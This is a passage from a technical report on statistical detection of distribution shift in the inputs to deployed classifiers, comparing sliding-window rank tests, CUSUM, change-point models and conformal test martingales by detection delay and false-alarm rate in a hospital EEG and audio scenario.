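| TRUST-LAPSE, images | 0.814 | 18 | 9 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, EEGs | 0.771 | 24 | 12 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, audio | 0.739 | 31 | 15 |
| A weak score | 0.600 | 175 | 88 |

TRUST-LAPSE uses longer windows than the formula requires in all three domains, with 25 scores for images and 50 for each of the other two. If the scores were independent, between 97% and 99.7% of fully shifted windows would have a test statistic above 1.96.

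Some real scores are as weak as the one in the last row, including Kent's reconstruction error when the familiar data were celebrity faces. The formula squares the distance from 0.5, so going from 0.739 to 0.6 multiplies the required window by almost six. At one clip a minute, 175 clips take nearly three hours to arrive.

Noether's formula assumes that $z$ varies equally with and without a shift. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, this slightly underestimates the detection rate. At an AUROC of 0.739, the standard deviation of $z$ in shifted windows is about 0.85 instead of 1, so windows of 31 scores detect about 93% of shifts instead of 90%. More importantly, a monitor that repeats the test after every clip needs a higher threshold, and therefore more scores.

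### Windows that contain a change point

Just after a change point, the test window still holds scores from the old regime. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of its inputs are OOD. A pair with an ID test score has a probability of 0.5 of being ordered as expected under a shift, and a pair with an OOD test score has a probability of $A$. The average over all pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U}{mn}\right]=0.5(1-\beta)+\beta A=0.5+\beta(A-0.5).$$

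The expected $z$ is therefore $\beta$ times its value for a fully shifted window. As the window slides over the change point, it rises linearly from 0 to that value over $w$ samples.

Dadalto and colleagues built windows of this kind from photographs, with values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and up to 1,000 images per window. They compared each window with 1,000 reference images using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Their combination of 14 scores had an AUROC of 0.93 on single images, and with windows of eight images it separated fully OOD windows from ID windows perfectly. This fits the calculation, which gives about five images for 90% power with the rank test.

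A boundary midway between the two group averages delays the flag by half a window at each end of a shift. A preset threshold can split the delay unevenly, but the two delays still add up to $w$. For the EEG score with windows of 50, a fully shifted window has an expected $z$ of 4.7, so the average $z$ passes 1.96 when $\beta$ reaches 0.42. The flag goes up after about 21 children's clips and clears after about 29 adult clips. With windows of 200, it would go up after about 42 clips and clear after about 158. With a low threshold, a long window therefore looks fast if one measures only the delay at the start of a shift.

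Because the rise is a straight line, a short regime raises the expected $z$ only in proportion to its length. If only 10 children's clips arrive, a window of 50 is never more than 20% OOD, and its expected $z$ peaks at 0.94, well below the midway boundary of 2.35. Even a window that contains all 10 clips has only about an 8% chance of being above the boundary, compared with about 1% for a window of adults alone. A regime shorter than half a window doesn't move the expected test value across a midway boundary, and one much shorter than that usually goes unnoticed. Similarly, if the adults return briefly between two long groups of children, the flag usually stays up.

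A shorter window helps only up to a point. For a regime of length $L$, the highest expected $z$ is

$$(A-0.5)\sqrt{6w}\ \text{ if } w\le L,\qquad (A-0.5)\,L\sqrt{6/w}\ \text{ if } w>L.$$

The first expression increases with $w$ and the second decreases, so the peak is at $w=L$. For a regime of 10 EEG clips, the peak is only about 2.1. With equal windows, a regime must last at least 24 clips for any $w$ to give 90% power at the 5% level.

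### OOD inputs scattered among normal ones

The same formula applies when OOD inputs never form a block. This could happen by chance, for instance if one patient in ten is a child and the clips arrive in random order. Someone could also do it deliberately, sending each unfamiliar input among nine normal ones to get it past a monitor.

Diluting the OOD inputs multiplies the expected $z$ by $\beta$ and the required window by $1/\beta^2$. For the audio score, with equal windows, 90% power and the 5% level:

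| Fraction of inputs that are OOD | Scores per window | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 31 |
| 50% | 123 | 61 |
| 25% | 491 | 123 |
| 10% | 3,066 | 307 |

When 10% of inputs are OOD, about 300 OOD inputs pass before the window can detect them reliably, ten times as many as when they arrive together. A very long reference window reduces the required window size from 3,066 inputs to about 1,500. The usual window of 50 is almost useless, since it would flag about 7% of the mixed windows, compared with 5% of windows with no OOD inputs.

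A monitor that counts how many scores exceed the 95th percentile of ID scores has the same weakness as one that uses ranks. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the proportion above that threshold rises only from 5% to 6.8% when a tenth of the inputs are OOD. Detecting this increase with the same power takes about 1,700 scores, even when the ID percentile is known exactly.

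Judging inputs one at a time avoids the dilution. At the threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs, the audio score flags 23% of OOD inputs. But at $\beta=0.1$, a batch of 1,000 inputs yields 23 correct flags and 45 false ones.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) assume this kind of stream in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, with each input independently OOD with probability $\gamma$. A human expert checks every flagged input and a small random sample of the others. The program uses the expert's verdicts to estimate the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID, then adjusts the threshold to keep that share below a limit such as 5%. The ideal threshold doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but it takes longer to find when OOD inputs are rare. They prove a bound on the time until the program can safely stop sending every input to the expert, with one term proportional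 to $1/\gamma$ and another proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. The method can cope with scattered OOD inputs, but it needs a steady supply of expert labels, which the hospital gets only slowly.

### A rough model of the total error

Suppose a stream alternates between ID and OOD regimes that each last $L$ samples. The following rough calculation, which is original to this report, estimates the proportion of samples that get the wrong label. It assumes that scores are independent, that test values have a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds of regime, that the boundary lies midway between the two group averages, and that $w$ is no larger than $L$.

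Error has two sources, and the first is the change points. For $w$ samples after each one, the test window mixes the two regimes, and the labels go from mostly wrong to mostly right. With a midway boundary, there are about as many wrong labels in the first half of this stretch as right labels in the second, so about half of the $w$ labels are wrong. There is one change point for every $L$ samples, so this adds about $w/(2L)$ to the error rate.

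The second source is noise inside a regime. The group averages are $(A-0.5)\sqrt{6w}$ apart, and the boundary is half of that distance from each. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the total is

$$\text{error}\approx\frac{w}{2L}+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(A-0.5)\sqrt{6w}}{2}\right).$$

For the audio score, with $A=0.739$, the second term is 7.2% for windows of 25, 1.9% for windows of 50 and 0.2% for windows of 100. Adding the first term gives:

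| Regime length $L$ | $w=25$ | $w=50$ | $w=100$ | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 27% | 50% | about 22 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 4% | 5% | about 63 |
| 5,000 | 7% | 2% | 1% | about 95 |

No window is best in every row. With regimes of 100 samples, nearly all the error of the longer windows comes from the change points. With regimes of 5,000, change points are so rare that most of the errors of the window of 25 come from noise.

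The best window grows much more slowly than regime length. Regimes that are 50 times longer need a window only about four times longer, because the noise term falls very quickly once the window is long enough. The error also changes little near the best window. At $L=1{,}000$, any window from 50 to 80 keeps it within half a percentage point of the minimum. A rough estimate of regime length is therefore enough to choose a reasonable window, provided the window isn't close to the length of the shortest regimes that matter.

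Windows longer than the regimes can do worse than random guessing. With regimes of 100 samples and a window of 150, the average test value crosses the boundary 75 samples after each change. Without noise, 75% of the labels would be wrong, and the flag would be up mostly while the inputs were ID.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula counts some errors twice, because it applies the noise term to the whole regime, including the $w$ samples that the change-point term already covers. This matters most for short regimes. Without the double counting, the 20% in the first row would be 18%.

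It also treats the noise in the reference window as new for each test window. The monitor draws only one reference window, and a two-group split adapts to that window's noise, so only the noise in the test window causes errors. This reduces the second term at $w=50$ from 1.9% to about 0.2%. A preset boundary benefits instead from a longer reference window. At $L=1{,}000$, a very long reference window would lower the best achievable error from 4.2% to 2.4% and the best test window from 63 to 38.

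Correlated scores have the opposite effect. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The average of 50 such scores varies about as much as the average of 17 independent ones. With a preset midway boundary, the noise term at $w=50$ then rises from 1.9% to about 7%, the same as for 25 independent scores. The figures for independent scores are therefore optimistic for EEGs, and the hospital should measure the correlation on its own recordings.

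The midway boundary is also an idealisation. Clustering produces one only after enough shifted windows have arrived, and with a preset threshold the two kinds of regime have different error rates. Both complications affect the change-point term less than the noise term, because the delays at the start and end of a shift still add up to about $w$.

Comparing the formula with experiments depends on how the experimenters count errors. Bhaskhar and colleagues don't count a delay as an error if their detector finds the change point within one window. That rule removes most of the formula's first term, so their error rates should be lower than the table's for short regimes.

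### Published theory on temporary changes

Researchers in quality control, navigation and signal processing usually use the term "transient change" for a change that lasts a limited time. One of the oldest tools for detecting such changes is the moving sum, which adds the last $w$ observations and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals with Exponential Family Distribution* (2022) cites 1970s work on moving-sum charts.

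The windowed rank test is itself a moving average. If $\hat F_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the fraction of reference scores below $y$, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\frac{U}{mn}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat F_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j).$$

The test converts each new score to its percentile in the reference window and averages the last $n$ percentiles. An average of a few dozen percentiles is close to normally distributed, so results about moving sums of normally distributed numbers should approximately apply.

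Noonan derives the same rise and fall as the mixed-window formula. As the window slides over a temporary change, the expected sum rises linearly, stays level and then falls. Its maximum is proportional to the length of the change or the window, whichever is shorter. Noonan then compares detection rates for windows from half to twice the length of the change, first for a change of one standard deviation lasting 10 samples and then for a change of half a standard deviation lasting 20 samples. All the tests have a mean time to false alarm of 500 samples. In both cases, detection is most likely when the window is as long as the change, which agrees with the peak at $w=L$ above.

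This seems to contradict the table, in which the best window for regimes of 1,000 is about 63. The results differ because they define success differently. In Noonan's comparison, an alarm gets full credit if it comes within twice the length of the change, so delay within that limit doesn't lower a test's score. A stream labeller, however, mislabels one more sample for each sample of delay, so its window should be only long enough to suppress noise. Someone who only wants to know whether a brief event occurred should match the window to the event's length.

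*Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that moving-average tests seem sensitive to a mismatch between the window length and the duration of the change. When the duration lies between two limits, Noonan recommends calculating the sum for every window length in that range and using the largest, after adjusting for length. This beat a single window unless the single window was close to the right length. However, it requires knowing the size of the shift, which an ordinary moving sum doesn't. Kifer and colleagues handled an unknown duration similarly, by running windows in parallel.

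### Detection with a deadline

The average delay is a poor measure for a temporary change, because a test can miss the change altogether. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration*, count any alarm after the change has disappeared as a miss. They minimise the worst-case probability of a miss while limiting the worst-case probability of a false alarm within a given period. They started from a more flexible test, related to the classical CUSUM method, that could give each possible starting point its own threshold. Optimising those thresholds reduced it to the finite moving average (FMA) test. For a change of known length $L$ with a constant effect, the FMA test raises an alarm at

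$$T=\inf\left\{t\ge L:\ \sum_{i=t-L+1}^{t}\log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)}\ge a\right\},$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities of the ID and OOD scores and $a$ is the threshold. In words, it adds up how strongly each of the last $L$ scores favours a change. For normal scores of equal spread, this is equivalent to averaging the scores themselves.

The exact error probabilities are hard to calculate because successive windows overlap. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, found simple upper bounds while working on satellite navigation, where a receiver has to warn its user of a corrupted signal within a fixed time. If $S_L$ is the sum over one window, the probabilities satisfy

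$$P_{\text{false}}\le 1-\big[P_0(S_L<a)\big]^{M},\qquad P_{\text{miss}}\le P_1(S_L<a),$$

where $M$ is the number of samples in the period that the false-alarm limit covers, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are probabilities without and with a change. The bound on misses is the chance that a completely changed window stays below the threshold. Earlier windows might also raise the alarm, so the true probability can only be lower.

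For normal scores with an AUROC of 0.739, the bounds require a threshold 3.76 standard deviations above the ID average to keep the chance of any false alarm in 600 ID samples below 5%, compared with 1.96 for a single test. With this threshold, the chance of missing a change is at most 22% if the change lasts 25 samples, 10% if it lasts about 31, and 0.4% if it lasts 50. The 31 samples needed for the 10% bound are about twice the 15 that Noether's formula gives for one rank test with a very long reference window. Windows chosen from Noether's formula alone are therefore too short for a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm.

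In *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022) also analysed systems that process data in separate batches instead of sliding a window along. If the batch is longer than the change, the worst-case probability of a miss is 1, because the change can start and end before the batch is complete. For small false-alarm probabilities and a shift in the mean of normally distributed data, the best batch is about half as long as the change, because a change that lasts $L$ samples always contains a complete batch of about $L/2$, wherever it starts. A sliding window can use all $L$ samples, because at some point it lines up with the whole change. A hospital that reviewed its EEG clips in batches of 50 could not rely on noticing a 40-clip visit in time, whereas a 50-clip window that moves one clip at a time would at some point be 80% OOD.

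### The half-window delay is avoidable in principle

Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, extend the theory to streams with several temporary changes. An alarm succeeds if it comes within the first $\xi$ samples of any change. They found a rule that is exactly optimal under one measure of success, the probability of detecting a randomly encountered change given that the detector is still running when the change begins.

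Their rule considers every possible starting point within the last $\xi$ samples, calculates the evidence for a change since that point, and adds the results. If a change began 10 samples ago, one term uses only those 10 samples and excludes the ID samples before them. The moving average has no such term, so it detects the change only after half of the window has changed. This delay of $w/2$ comes from weighting the samples equally and can be avoided. The hidden Markov model also detects changes sooner for a similar reason, taking about 11 clips at the EEG score's AUROC, compared with 25 for a moving average with a window of 50.

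The gain requires knowing both densities, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and the proof assumes independent samples. Tajer and Heydari warn that the exact guarantees generally don't hold when the densities are estimated. A rank test needs neither density. *Sequential detection of an unknown transient change profile* (2025) adapts the FMA test to changes whose size and shape over time are unknown, but still assumes normal data.

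A simpler version of Tajer and Heydari's rule, with a constant threshold, approaches the best possible worst-case performance when false alarms are rare and $\xi$ is large compared with

$$\frac{\log\varepsilon}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_1\,\|\,F_0)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the required average run length. The denominator is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each OOD sample adds. For normally distributed scores with the EEG score's AUROC, the divergence is about 0.55. With an average run length of 10,000 clips, or about a week, the ratio is about 17 clips. This is of the same order as the windows of 24 from Noether's formula, so even a detector that knows both distributions needs a similar amount of data to keep false alarms that rare.

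### How far apart change points must be

Tajer and Heydari require each change to last at least $\xi$ samples, but a single ID sample between two changes is enough to count them as separate. The gap can be this short because their detector stops at its first alarm, so it has to detect the start of a change but not the stream's return to normal.

A stream labeller needs more space between change points. If $g$ adult clips arrive between two long runs of children's clips, the window always contains at least $w-g$ children's clips. The average test value falls below a boundary midway between the two levels only if $g$ is greater than $w/2$, and it reaches the normal ID level only if $g$ is at least $w$. The same limits apply to a run of children's clips between two runs of adult clips. With windows of 50, the hospital can expect to notice visits of more than 25 clips and to see the full effect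 of visits of 50 or more. When change points are at least $w$ samples apart, the test value can rise fully or return to normal before the next change.

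## Mathematical evidence: false alarms under continuous testing

A monitor that repeats a 5% test throughout a deployment has much more than a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The exact chance depends on how many scores the windows share and on the quality of the reference window, which every test uses.

### How a 5% error rate adds up

Suppose the monitor tests once every 50 clips, so the windows don't overlap, and its reference window is long enough to add no noise. Each test then has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, one test in 20 raises a false alarm, so the average run length is 1,000 samples, or about 17 hours of one-minute clips. The hospital's stream starts with 600 adult clips, enough for 12 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them is $1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$.

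If the monitor tests after every clip instead, it still flags 5% of ID windows on average, or about 50 per 1,000 samples. These flags come in clusters because consecutive windows of 50 share 49 scores. A rough approximation for moving averages gives four or five clusters per 1,000 samples, with about 11 flags in each. The first false alarm comes after about 250 samples on average, and the chance of at least one during the first 600 adult clips rises to about 90%.

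Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, simulated a similar case by drawing 100 values from an unchanging normal distribution and applying a t-test to the first 20, then to the first 21, and so on up to all 100. At the 5% level, 23% of their 10,000 runs had at least one false alarm. If the 81 tests had been independent, 98% of runs would have had one. The average across all runs was 4.1 false alarms, so runs with at least one had about 18 on average. Reducing the level to 0.1% cut the chance of any false alarm in a run to 0.7%.

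### One reference window, reused

Those figures leave out the noise in the reference window, which contributes half of the variance of $U$ when the two windows are equally long. Without a shift, the test value is then approximately

$$z=\frac{R+T}{\sqrt2},$$

where $R$ depends only on the reference scores, $T$ depends only on the test scores, and both follow the standard bell curve.

The test flags a window when $|z|>1.96$, or equivalently when $|R+T|>2.77$. The false-flag rate is therefore 0.6% at $R=0$ and 22% at $R=2$, the rate given earlier for an unrepresentative reference window. The table also includes longer reference windows, and all test windows contain 50 scores.

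| Reference scores | Reference at its average ($R=0$) | One standard deviation off | Two standard deviations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| 200 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 6.6% |

With 50 reference scores and non-overlapping windows, the average run length is about 8,900 samples in the first case and 230 in the last. With 1,000 reference scores, this difference almost disappears. The hospital can't tell from the test value which kind of reference window it has drawn, but it could find out by running the monitor on a long recording of held-out adults.

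### Average run length and CUSUM

Because a 5% level is a poor guide to false alarms over a long deployment, engineers usually set the threshold to give the average run length they want. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) argue that one false alarm per 100 observations may be too many if each alarm leads to retraining, and that one per 5,000 may be necessary. They also suspect that many researchers test detectors on streams too short to demonstrate such a rate.

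The standard method for a chosen run length is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the evidence for a shift and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

$$C_t=\max\left\{0,\ C_{t-1}+\log\frac{f_1(s_t)}{f_0(s_t)}\right\},\qquad C_0=0.$$

As before, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities of ID and OOD scores. The test raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. With the reset, there is no need to choose a window length, because ID scores from long ago can't keep the total low.

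Suppose that ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that the AUROC is 0.739, as it is for the audio clips. A score $s$, measured in standard deviations above the ID average, then adds $0.91(s-0.45)$ to the total $C_t$. If $C_t$ starts at 0, the scores 0.2, 1.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.6 would bring it to 0, 0.77, 1.17, 0.85 and 1.89 in turn. The total rises by 0.41 per OOD sample on average and tends to fall by the same amount per ID sample.

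Lorden proposed a way to compare such procedures in 1971. Among all procedures with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the best is the one with the smallest worst-case average delay, which is the WADD from the opening section. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, summarise the results. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal, in both cases for independent scores with known densities. In that limit, the smallest possible delay is approximately the same ratio as in Tajer and Heydari's condition:

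$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_1\,\|\,F_0)}.$$

For normal scores with equal spread, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the denominator is the square of $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $A$ is the AUROC. The divergence for the audio score is 0.41, so with one false alarm per 1,000 samples the delay is $6.9/0.41\approx17$ samples.

| Score | AUROC | Delay, one false alarm per 1,000 | Delay, one per 10,000 |
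|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-LAPSE, images | 0.814 | 9 | 12 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, EEGs | 0.771 | 13 | 17 |
| TRUST-LAPSE, audio | 0.739 | 17 | 22 |
| A weak score | 0.600 | 108 | 143 |

When the score is good, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection only slightly, by five or six samples for the audio monitor. Detection with a weak score is slow at any false-alarm rate.

The formula keeps only the largest term, so it somewhat overestimates the detection delay at one false alarm per 1,000 samples. Setting $h=\log 1{,}000\approx6.9$ always guarantees the required run length, but a threshold of about 5 is enough for these scores. With that threshold, CUSUM needs about 12 samples to detect the shift. A one-sided rank test with windows of 50 and a very long reference window would need about 20 at the same false-alarm rate. The rank test needs more because it weights all 50 scores equally and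 does not use the densities.

Like the hidden Markov model, CUSUM needs $f_1$. If the hospital doesn't know $f_1$, it can guess the smallest shift that matters and design the sum for that shift, but then the delay in detecting other shifts will be longer than the optimum. To clear the flag when the adults return, the hospital can run a second CUSUM with $f_0$ and $f_1$ exchanged.

### Change-point models and calibrated thresholds

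Ross and Adams developed a method in 2012 that needs neither density. At each time $t$, their change-point model splits the whole history at every possible point, applies a two-sample test to the parts before and after the split, and keeps the largest normalised statistic, $W_t$. If $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h_t$, the monitor raises an alarm, and the best split is its estimate of the change point. The largest of many statistics is often high even when nothing has changed, so the thresholds come from simulations. They rise over time so that

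$$P(W_t>h_t\mid\text{no change and no earlier alarm})=\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk of a false alarm per sample, so the average run length is $1/\alpha$. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 samples on average requires $\alpha=0.001$, while the conventional 0.05 would produce one every 20 samples.

Ackerman and colleagues compared this model with repeated Mann-Whitney tests on streams of 120 batches of 16 images. They reduced each batch to one value, the divergence between its average features and those of the training set. From batch 60, images of a new class replaced the familiar ones, either at once or gradually over about 20 batches. The Mann-Whitney test compared the latest 20 values with the 20 before them, at the 5% level. With 15 pairs of image classes, two measures of divergence and two kinds of change, each method ran on 60 streams.

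| Change and divergence measure | Mean delay in batches, Mann-Whitney | Mean delay in batches, change-point model | False alarms in 15 streams, Mann-Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, Kullback-Leibler | 14.3 | 19.6 | 6 |
| Gradual, cosine | 12.6 | 18.1 | 32 |
| Sudden, Kullback-Leibler | 5.7 | 6.9 | 43 |
| Sudden, cosine | 5.7 | 7.0 | 37 |

The change-point model raised no false alarms and detected every change. The Mann-Whitney test also detected every change, but only after 118 false alarms in total. These false alarms were heavily clustered, and in one stream 14 of the 20 tests before the change gave one.

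Some of the Mann-Whitney test's apparent speed probably comes from the same clusters. When the change was sudden, the test made four detections in the first shifted batch, all in streams where it had already raised at least three false alarms. One new value out of 40 can hardly change the result of a rank test, so these four detections were probably false alarms that continued past the change point.

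Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022) apply the constant-risk principle to a sliding window in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*. They resample ID data to simulate many streams without a change and calculate the test value at each step. The first threshold is the level that a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the simulated streams exceed. They remove those streams and set each later threshold the same way, using only the streams that remain. The simulated windows overlap just as the real ones do, so the thresholds account for clustering.

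The rank test from the earlier sections could use the same procedure. If the simulations keep the monitor's actual reference window, the thresholds also correct for a window that is unrepresentative by chance. The simulations need far more ID data than the reference window contains, and for EEGs the hospital would have to resample long unbroken stretches of recording to preserve the correlation between neighbouring samples.

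### Test martingales

A minimum average run length still allows false alarms, and one is practically certain if the monitor runs long enough. With an average run length of 10,000 one-minute clips, the hospital would have about 50 false alarms a year. A test martingale gives a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen level, such as 5%.

The idea comes from gambling. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new score before it arrives. The bets are fair, meaning that without a shift the gambler can't expect to gain. If $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ scores and $b_t$ is the factor by which the bet multiplies it, then

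$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,b_t(s_t),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,b_t(s_t)\mid\text{past scores}\,]\le1.$$

Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich:

$$P\left(M_t\ge\tfrac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha.$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The limit can be explained by picturing many gamblers who each stop on reaching 20. If more than 5% of them succeeded, their average wealth would be above 1, which is impossible with fair bets.

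A simple bet uses the rank of the new score. Let $p_t$ be the fraction of reference scores below it. With a perfect reference and no shift, $p_t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, so the factor

$$b_t=1+\eta_t\,(p_t-0.5)$$

is fair for any stake $\eta_t$ between −2 and 2 that the gambler chooses in advance. With a stake of 1, a score that exceeds 90% of the reference multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one that exceeds 30% multiplies it by 0.8. After a shift, the average of $p_t$ equals the AUROC. For the audio score, a constant stake of 1 would take the wealth to 20 in about 15 samples, if the gambler started betting at the change point.

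The windowed test averages these same ranks, while the martingale multiplies bets on them over the whole stream. For small stakes, the logarithm of the wealth is roughly the stake times the running sum of $p_t-0.5$, so the martingale, like the windowed test, is poor at detecting a shift that leaves the average rank at 0.5.

### When shifted data enter the reference

Because no real reference is perfect, conformal test martingales, the original version of the idea, add every new score to the reference pool. A score's rank in this growing pool is its conformal p-value. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform, so the bets are exactly fair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the 5% guarantee for a family of bets. *Retrain or not retrain* proposes running such martingales alongside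 any prediction algorithm to decide when it needs retraining.

After a shift, OOD scores enter the growing pool and make later OOD scores look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this contamination. They show it on a simulated stream with 100 reference scores, 300 ID scores and then 2,000 scores whose average is one standard deviation higher. The ranks jump at the change point and then drift back towards 0.5. The expected rank is 0.76 at first, 0.63 after 400 shifted scores and 0.54 after 2,000.

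A stream that is OOD from the beginning is even harder to detect, because its scores are exchangeable with each other. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran 50 conformal martingales on such a stream without a prior pool of ID data, and their wealth did not grow. When the shift came a little later, after some ID data, the martingales did better, but only a small fraction detected a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

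### Betting against a fixed reference

The obvious solution of ranking every score against a fixed set of ID scores, as the windowed test does, is again vulnerable to an unlucky reference set. If ID scores have an average rank of 0.54 in a particular reference set, a gambler who bets on high ranks will gain steadily even without a shift. Shaer and colleagues tested this method, and its false-alarm rate exceeded 5% even with large reference sets.

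Their conditional conformal test martingale charges the gambler for this possible error. Let $\hat p_t$ be the rank of the new score among $n$ fixed reference scores. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far such ranks can be from the true percentiles. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none is off by more than

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bet then becomes

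$$b_t=1+\kappa\left[\eta_t(\hat p_t-0.5)-|\eta_t|\,\epsilon\right],$$

where $\kappa=1/(0.5+\epsilon)$ keeps the factor between 0 and 2 for stakes between −1 and 1. The gambler gains only when the rank is more than $\epsilon$ away from 0.5 in the direction of the bet. An unlucky reference set can't produce a steady profit unless its error is larger than $\epsilon$.

The program chooses the stake $\eta_t$ before each score using the online Newton step, which moves the stake in the direction that would have earned more on the previous score and takes smaller steps as the data accumulate. Shaer and colleagues also set stakes smaller than 0.1 to zero. Otherwise the stake would fluctuate around zero while the stream is ID, and the gambler would slowly lose wealth and have to win it back after a shift.

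The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reference set is one for which the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Shaer and colleagues used $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$ in their synthetic experiments. By a formula from Liu and colleagues, the chance of a false alarm averaged over all reference sets is then at most $0.05+0.95\times0.1=14.5\%$. A smaller $\delta$ lowers this limit but requires a larger correction for the finite reference set.

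Shaer and colleagues also prove that the test eventually detects any shift with a positive effective signal, which is the distance of the average rank from 0.5 minus the average charge:

$$\Delta=\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat p_t]-0.5\right|-\mathbb{E}[\epsilon].$$

The expected delay is at most of the order of $\Delta^{-2}\ln(1/(\alpha\Delta))$. The size of the reference set is therefore crucial, because a smaller set leaves less signal. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta=0.1$, the deduction for the finite reference set is 0.04, which leaves the audio score with a signal of 0.20. With 50 reference scores, as in TRUST-LAPSE, the deduction is 0.17 and the signal falls to 0.07. A score with an AUROC of 0.6 needs at least 150 reference scores to have a positive signal.

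In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the conditional version detected shifts sooner than the standard one, whether the change was immediate, delayed by 200 to 600 samples, or gradual. Shaer and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise and blur. They used the entropy of a classifier's output as the score, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The conditional version was faster with 500 or more reference images but not with 100. Digital corruptions took longest to detect.

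### Shifts that come late

This design is weak when a shift comes late, and a hospital's monitor may run for weeks before anything changes. The charge reduces the gambler's wealth on every bet, including those made while the stream is ID. With 1,000 reference scores, a constant stake of 0.5 loses about 7% of the wealth per ID sample, so less than a thousandth remains after 100 samples. Ignoring small stakes reduces the loss but slows the reaction to a shift, and the best cut-off depends on how long the stream stays ID.

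Liu and colleagues solve this by treating the bets as investments in three assets. The first is cash, which keeps its value. The second gains when ranks are high and the third gains when they are low, both after the charge for reference error. For instance, staking 0.3 on high ranks is the same as keeping 70% in cash and investing 30% in the second asset. Algorithms for choosing investments then apply, and they use Cover's universal portfolio, which has no settings to tune. It averages over all constant mixes of the three assets and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far.

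They start a new universal portfolio at every sample. Each receives a small share of the initial wealth and holds it in cash until its turn, so the portfolio that starts just after the change point has lost nothing. The share for sample $s$ is

$$\pi_s=\ln2\left(\frac1{\ln(s+1)}-\frac1{\ln(s+2)}\right).$$

These shares add up to 1, so the total is still the wealth of a single gambler and the 5% guarantee holds. The shares also shrink slowly. The first portfolio receives 37% of the wealth, and the one that starts after 4,000 samples receives about 2.5 millionths. To reach 20 on its own, the first must grow by a factor of 54 and the later one by a factor of about 8 million. Wealth grows exponentially after a shift, so the time needed is proportional to the logarithm of the factor, which is 4.0 for the first portfolio and 15.9 for the later one. The later portfolio therefore takes only about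 four times as long.

The expected delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid this growth, even if it knows both distributions. For every large $t$, there is some shift time between $t$ and $2t$ at which the expected delay is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(t/\alpha)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F_1\,\|\,F_0)}.$$

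For the audio score, this expression is about 39 samples after a year of one-minute clips. CUSUM's worst-case delay doesn't depend on when the shift comes, because it allows a steady rate of false alarms. The hospital has to choose between occasional false alarms with a predictable delay and a lifetime limit on false alarms with a delay that slowly grows.

The experiments agree with the theory. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, Shaer and colleagues' method had a median delay of 24 samples when the shift was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 ID samples. The restarting method's delay grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 samples each time the ID period became 2.7 times longer. After 4,000 ID samples, the restarting method detected 90% of the one-standard-deviation shifts within 72 samples, while Shaer and colleagues' method took 245.

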